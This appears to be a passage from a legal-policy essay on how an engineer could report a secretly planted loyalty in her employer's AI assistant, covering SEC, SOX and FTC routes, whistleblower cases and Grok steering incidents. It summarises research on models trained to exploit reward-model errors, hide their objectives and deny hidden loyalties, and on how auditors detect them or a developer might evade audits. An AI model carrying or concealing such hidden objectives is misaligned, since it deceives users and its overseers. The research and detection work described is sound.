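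The developer might also say that the assistant earns too little to matter to investors. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, however, whether a misstatement is material doesn't depend on numbers alone. Other factors include whether it hides an unlawful transaction. Companies have also told investors that a model's outputs can hurt the business. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with Grok, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Slanted purchasing advice is far less serious than such images, so the comparison supports only her general point that outputs can matter to investors.

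SOX would also protect a report of wire fraud, even if it didn't mention investors. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that obtaining money through an important lie can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose financially. That would seem to cover customers who paid for impartial advice and got something else. In the first ruling against Baig, the judge wanted facts that matched the elements of the offence, so the engineer should say who made the promise, who knew it was false, what customers paid and how the company communicated with them.

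### Applying Zatko's method

Zatko could compare Twitter's conduct with an FTC consent order. An engineer exposing a hidden model loyalty would want a similar order that forbids her employer from misrepresenting how its model behaves. Meta, Google and X are all under long-term FTC orders, but these concern people's personal information.

Meta's 2020 order forbids it to misrepresent how it protects, uses and shares users' information. Google accepted a similar order in 2011, after it used Gmail users' contacts to start its Buzz social network. That order runs until at least October 2031. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved X's order in 2022 as part of a settlement, when the company was still called Twitter. The order bans false statements about "Covered Information", which means information from or about an individual consumer, such as a name, an email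 address or a location.

None of these orders would cover a false claim that an assistant is impartial between suppliers. They could apply if the assistant used personal data to steer buyers. For example, it might read a buyer's private messages to judge when he was in a hurry, and recommend the chief executive's firm only then. If the company had said that it processed private messages only to deliver them, it would have misrepresented its use of personal information. The engineer couldn't make this argument, because the assistant in that case responds to the bidders' names.

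Secretly retraining an assistant could also breach X's order. Before X changes a product that uses Covered Information, it must assess the risks to that information, then either write a privacy review or document why the change poses no material risk. People who retrain a model in secret probably would not write either document. If the assistant handled personal data and the order applied, the missing document could be easier to prove than the favouritism, though the FTC would be punishing a privacy failure and not the hidden loyalty.

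X's order probably does not bind xAI or SpaceX. The order covers Twitter's "successors and assigns", so it would fully bind either company if that company had legally replaced X. But X Corp. still exists and petitioned the FTC in its own name in May 2026, after both takeovers. The order's rules on the security programme and outside assessments also extend to businesses that X controls, but not to the companies that own X. The ban on misrepresentation also covers people who knowingly act together with X, which could include xAI staff who handle X users' data. No court is known to have ruled on any of this.

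Even the existing link between X's order and Grok is narrow. X says the order hinders its work on AI, and Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that Grok trains on US users' posts by default. But the order excludes information that users intend to make public, so most public posts fall outside it. The order also may not last, since X has petitioned the FTC to end it and the petition is apparently still undecided.

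| Developer | Listed in late November 2026 | FTC order | Coverage of a false claim about whom a model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | None known | None |
| Google | Yes, through Alphabet | 2011 order | Only if the claim concerns personal information |
| Meta | Yes | 2020 order | Only if the claim concerns personal information |
| OpenAI | No | None known | None |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | 2022 order on X, which probably does not bind xAI | Only if the order applies and the claim concerns personal information |

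Without an order, the FTC could still treat the false promise as ordinary deception, and its proposed policy statement of July 2026 would support that. But it could not seek a civil penalty, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling removed its usual way of recovering customers' money in federal court.

The FTC's main alternative is to win a case in its internal process and then sue for refunds over dishonest conduct. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would stop litigating consumer protection cases internally, according to National Law Review's *FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson Signals Reduction in Administrative Litigation* (2026). If it does, a developer that refuses to settle may have less to fear from a first offence, though the FTC could still ask a court to order the developer to stop.

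### What the engineer could show a regulator

Haugen's evidence needed little explanation because anyone can understand what Facebook's researchers wrote about teenage girls and body image. Her lawyer, John Tye, told The Markup that when she first called him, he understood within a few minutes that the case would be significant. By contrast, most of the engineer's evidence consists of bid comparisons, and each looks reasonable when read alone.

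The chat message is the exception. A journalist or juror could understand it at once, and it suggests a motive that no test of the model could reveal. But it is second-hand evidence about the chief executive. The manager may have misunderstood him, or used his name to end an argument. To prove what the chief executive knew, as the investors suing Meta had to do for each executive, the engineer would need a message from him, minutes of a meeting, or testimony from the manager, who may be the only witness if the order was given aloud.

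The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would add little to the employee's disclosure that a regulator could read. They are also probably the company's most valuable trade secret, so copying them could give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her.

A better plan would be for the employee to record where the evidence is, listing each file's name, the date of the edit, who made it, and the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the company later gave investigators an altered file, its hash would not match the one she recorded. She should ask a lawyer before copying anything else, since this list might be enough for the SEC to demand the originals.

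She could also help investigators test the assistant. They could write 200 pairs of nearly equal bids and assign the suppliers' names at random, so that the chief executive's company had the better bid about half the time. An assistant without a preference would choose his company about 100 times. If it chose his company 120 times, the result would be hard to explain by chance, which would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

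A result like that would show that the assistant had a preference, but not that anyone had planned it. The assistant might have learned from ordinary web pages that the company was reliable, or developed an unplanned bias towards its maker's chief executive. To distinguish these explanations from deliberate manipulation, investigators could run the same test on the version from before the edit. Better still, they could have the model trained twice, with and without the 3,000 rewritten examples. Either comparison would require the developer's cooperation or a legal demand.

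### How easily auditors find a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how well outsiders could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during post-training. They gave it invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong and to use similar tricks. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective when users asked about it.

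Four teams then had three days to investigate, knowing that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, questioned the model and used tools that pick out patterns in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

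This suggests that access matters a lot, although four teams are a small sample and the members' skill may explain part of the difference. Unlike the teams, who had to work out what to look for, the engineer could tell investigators which companies the assistant favours and in what kind of decision. Her tip would be more useful than the weights, because an outside expert who had it might confirm the preference through the ordinary customer interface.

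*AuditBench*, a larger test in 2026 by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives this view some support. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not admit these behaviours when asked directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less.

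In the same study, hidden behaviours were harder to detect when researchers had trained the model on example conversations rather than on documents describing the behaviours. The manager in the hypothetical used examples, which is the harder case. Neither experiment involved a company that wanted the auditors to fail. A developer under investigation could withdraw the model, or retrain it to behave well on the suspected comparisons, before anyone tested it.

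### Steering that outsiders found in Grok

Outsiders have discovered some cases of model steering without an insider's help. In February 2025, users asked Grok for its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking. xAI removed the line.

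In May, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. It promised tighter review and started publishing its prompts.

That July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When Simon Willison, a programmer, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its visible search log included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align with them. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI changed the prompt to stop it.

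Users found these problems because they could see the instructions or searches, or because the answers were absurd. The engineer's employer could publish its entire system prompt without revealing the preference, which is in the training data. No single answer would look strange to a customer, either.

Outsiders also had no good way to check xAI's explanations. The company twice blamed an employee, but only someone with access to its records could tell who made the change and whether anyone senior approved it. The developer in the hypothetical could give the same explanation and dismiss the manager. The engineer's chat message would then matter more than any test of the model, because it is her only evidence that the order came from above.

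### Reporting to the people who gave the order

Zatko's colleagues knew about Twitter's security problems but did not want to pay to fix them, so he could hope to change their minds with better figures. The engineer would be telling her managers about something they had arranged. Reporting it to the manager who made the edit would mainly warn him that somebody had noticed. He could delete the thread, restore the original examples and retrain the assistant within weeks.

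SOX protects some internal reports, but the company's investigators may ultimately answer to the chief executive. The audit committee, the independent directors who oversee a listed company's accounts, is a better recipient. By law it must accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. A complaint about an undisclosed benefit to the chief executive's other companies arguably qualifies, but one framed as a matter of AI ethics may not.

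The committee can help only if its members are willing to oppose the chief executive. That can be difficult at a company like SpaceX, which told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk, its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, would be able to decide who sits on the board. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* puts his share of the votes at 85 percent. An engineer at such a company who wanted to question the chief executive's orders would find few people whom the chief executive could not remove.

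By comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times. This would give them much less control over the directors, unless their shares carry extra votes.

The *Digital Realty* ruling gives the engineer one reason to file with the SEC before she tells anyone at work. Filing first would also let the SEC demand that the company preserve its records before the manager knew of the complaint. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and the threat of prosecution might deter the manager even if loyalty to the chief executive did not.

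Anonymity would protect the engineer less than it protected Haugen. Thousands of Facebook employees had access to the research Haugen copied, so the documents alone did not identify her. Only 12 people can open the engineer's data. If three of them made or approved the change and four have not looked at the files for months, the company has five suspects. The SEC can keep the engineer's name secret, but it can't ask the company about the rewritten examples without revealing that one of a few people told it.

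Access records would make the search even easier. Julia Angwin, who interviewed Tye for The Markup, noted that technology companies monitor their employees closely. At Twitter, Zatko often could not tell who had opened a file, which would have protected someone who copied it but also helped someone who altered it. A developer with good logs has evidence of who changed the training data and who has read the edit history. The engineer found the change during her normal work, so she should avoid unusual searches afterwards.

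If the company did guess her identity, this could help her in court. An engineer on a short list of suspects could argue, as Baig did, that her employer at least suspected her. But she would need evidence that the list existed, and she would probably get it only after losing her job.

Her own shares could also complicate her decision to report. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of people paper millionaires, including current and former employees. An engineer among them would reduce her own wealth and her colleagues' by reporting the company. If she sold her shares after finding the edit but before the public knew, she could be accused of insider trading. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened employees' equity directly, and a falling share price would have a similar effect without any contract.

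### What newer laws would change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. It would probably not cover an employee who reports that a model slants its purchasing advice. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 and which is not known to have passed, would protect reports of any federal violation in the development or use of AI, at both private and listed companies. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. That would help an engineer there if the loyalty broke one of the Act's rules, such as its ban on harmful manipulation.

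### Predictions, from the best supported to the least

The known cases are a biased sample, because insiders who gave up, settled quietly or never found a lawyer rarely appear in the news. The engineer's prospects are therefore probably worse than these cases suggest. With that reservation, they support the following predictions:

1. The developer will attack her work or her motives. Twitter and Meta cited poor performance against Zatko, Baig and Wynn-Williams, and a Facebook executive called Haugen's documents stolen. She should keep copies of her performance reviews, if her lawyer agrees, from before she reports anything.

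2. She will wait years to learn whether the law protected her, and may never find out. None of the insiders at Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp or OpenAI is known to have won a final ruling, and Murray waited nearly fourteen years for nothing.

3. Press coverage will change the company's conduct sooner than a federal regulator will. OpenAI dropped most of its exit terms within days of the first reports, while neither the SEC nor the FTC is known to have penalised anyone over Haugen's or Zatko's complaints. State attorneys general may eventually achieve more, but the evidence for that comes mainly from Haugen's case, which involved harm to children.

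4. The developer will restrict access to its training data afterwards. Facebook did this with some internal discussions after Haugen's disclosures. This is one company's reaction, but a developer would have an extra reason to copy it, because the same restrictions also protect its trade secrets.

5. Outside experts will be able to confirm the preference once she tells them what to test. The statistics are simple, and *AuditBench* suggests that questioning a model can work well. The prediction could still fail if the developer changed the model first, and no one has tried this against a company that was hiding a real loyalty.

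6. Her complaint to the SEC will have a better legal basis than Haugen's complaint about ranking. A flat promise of impartiality resembles Facebook's claim that its rules applied to everyone, which survived an early challenge in the investors' lawsuit. That is only one trial judge's ruling.

7. The FTC will take up the case. The proposed policy statement would support a case, but no known order covers the conduct, and Zatko's allegations have led to no announced finding. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the ruling on commissioners that Keith describes, a chief executive with friends in the White House might also have less to fear.
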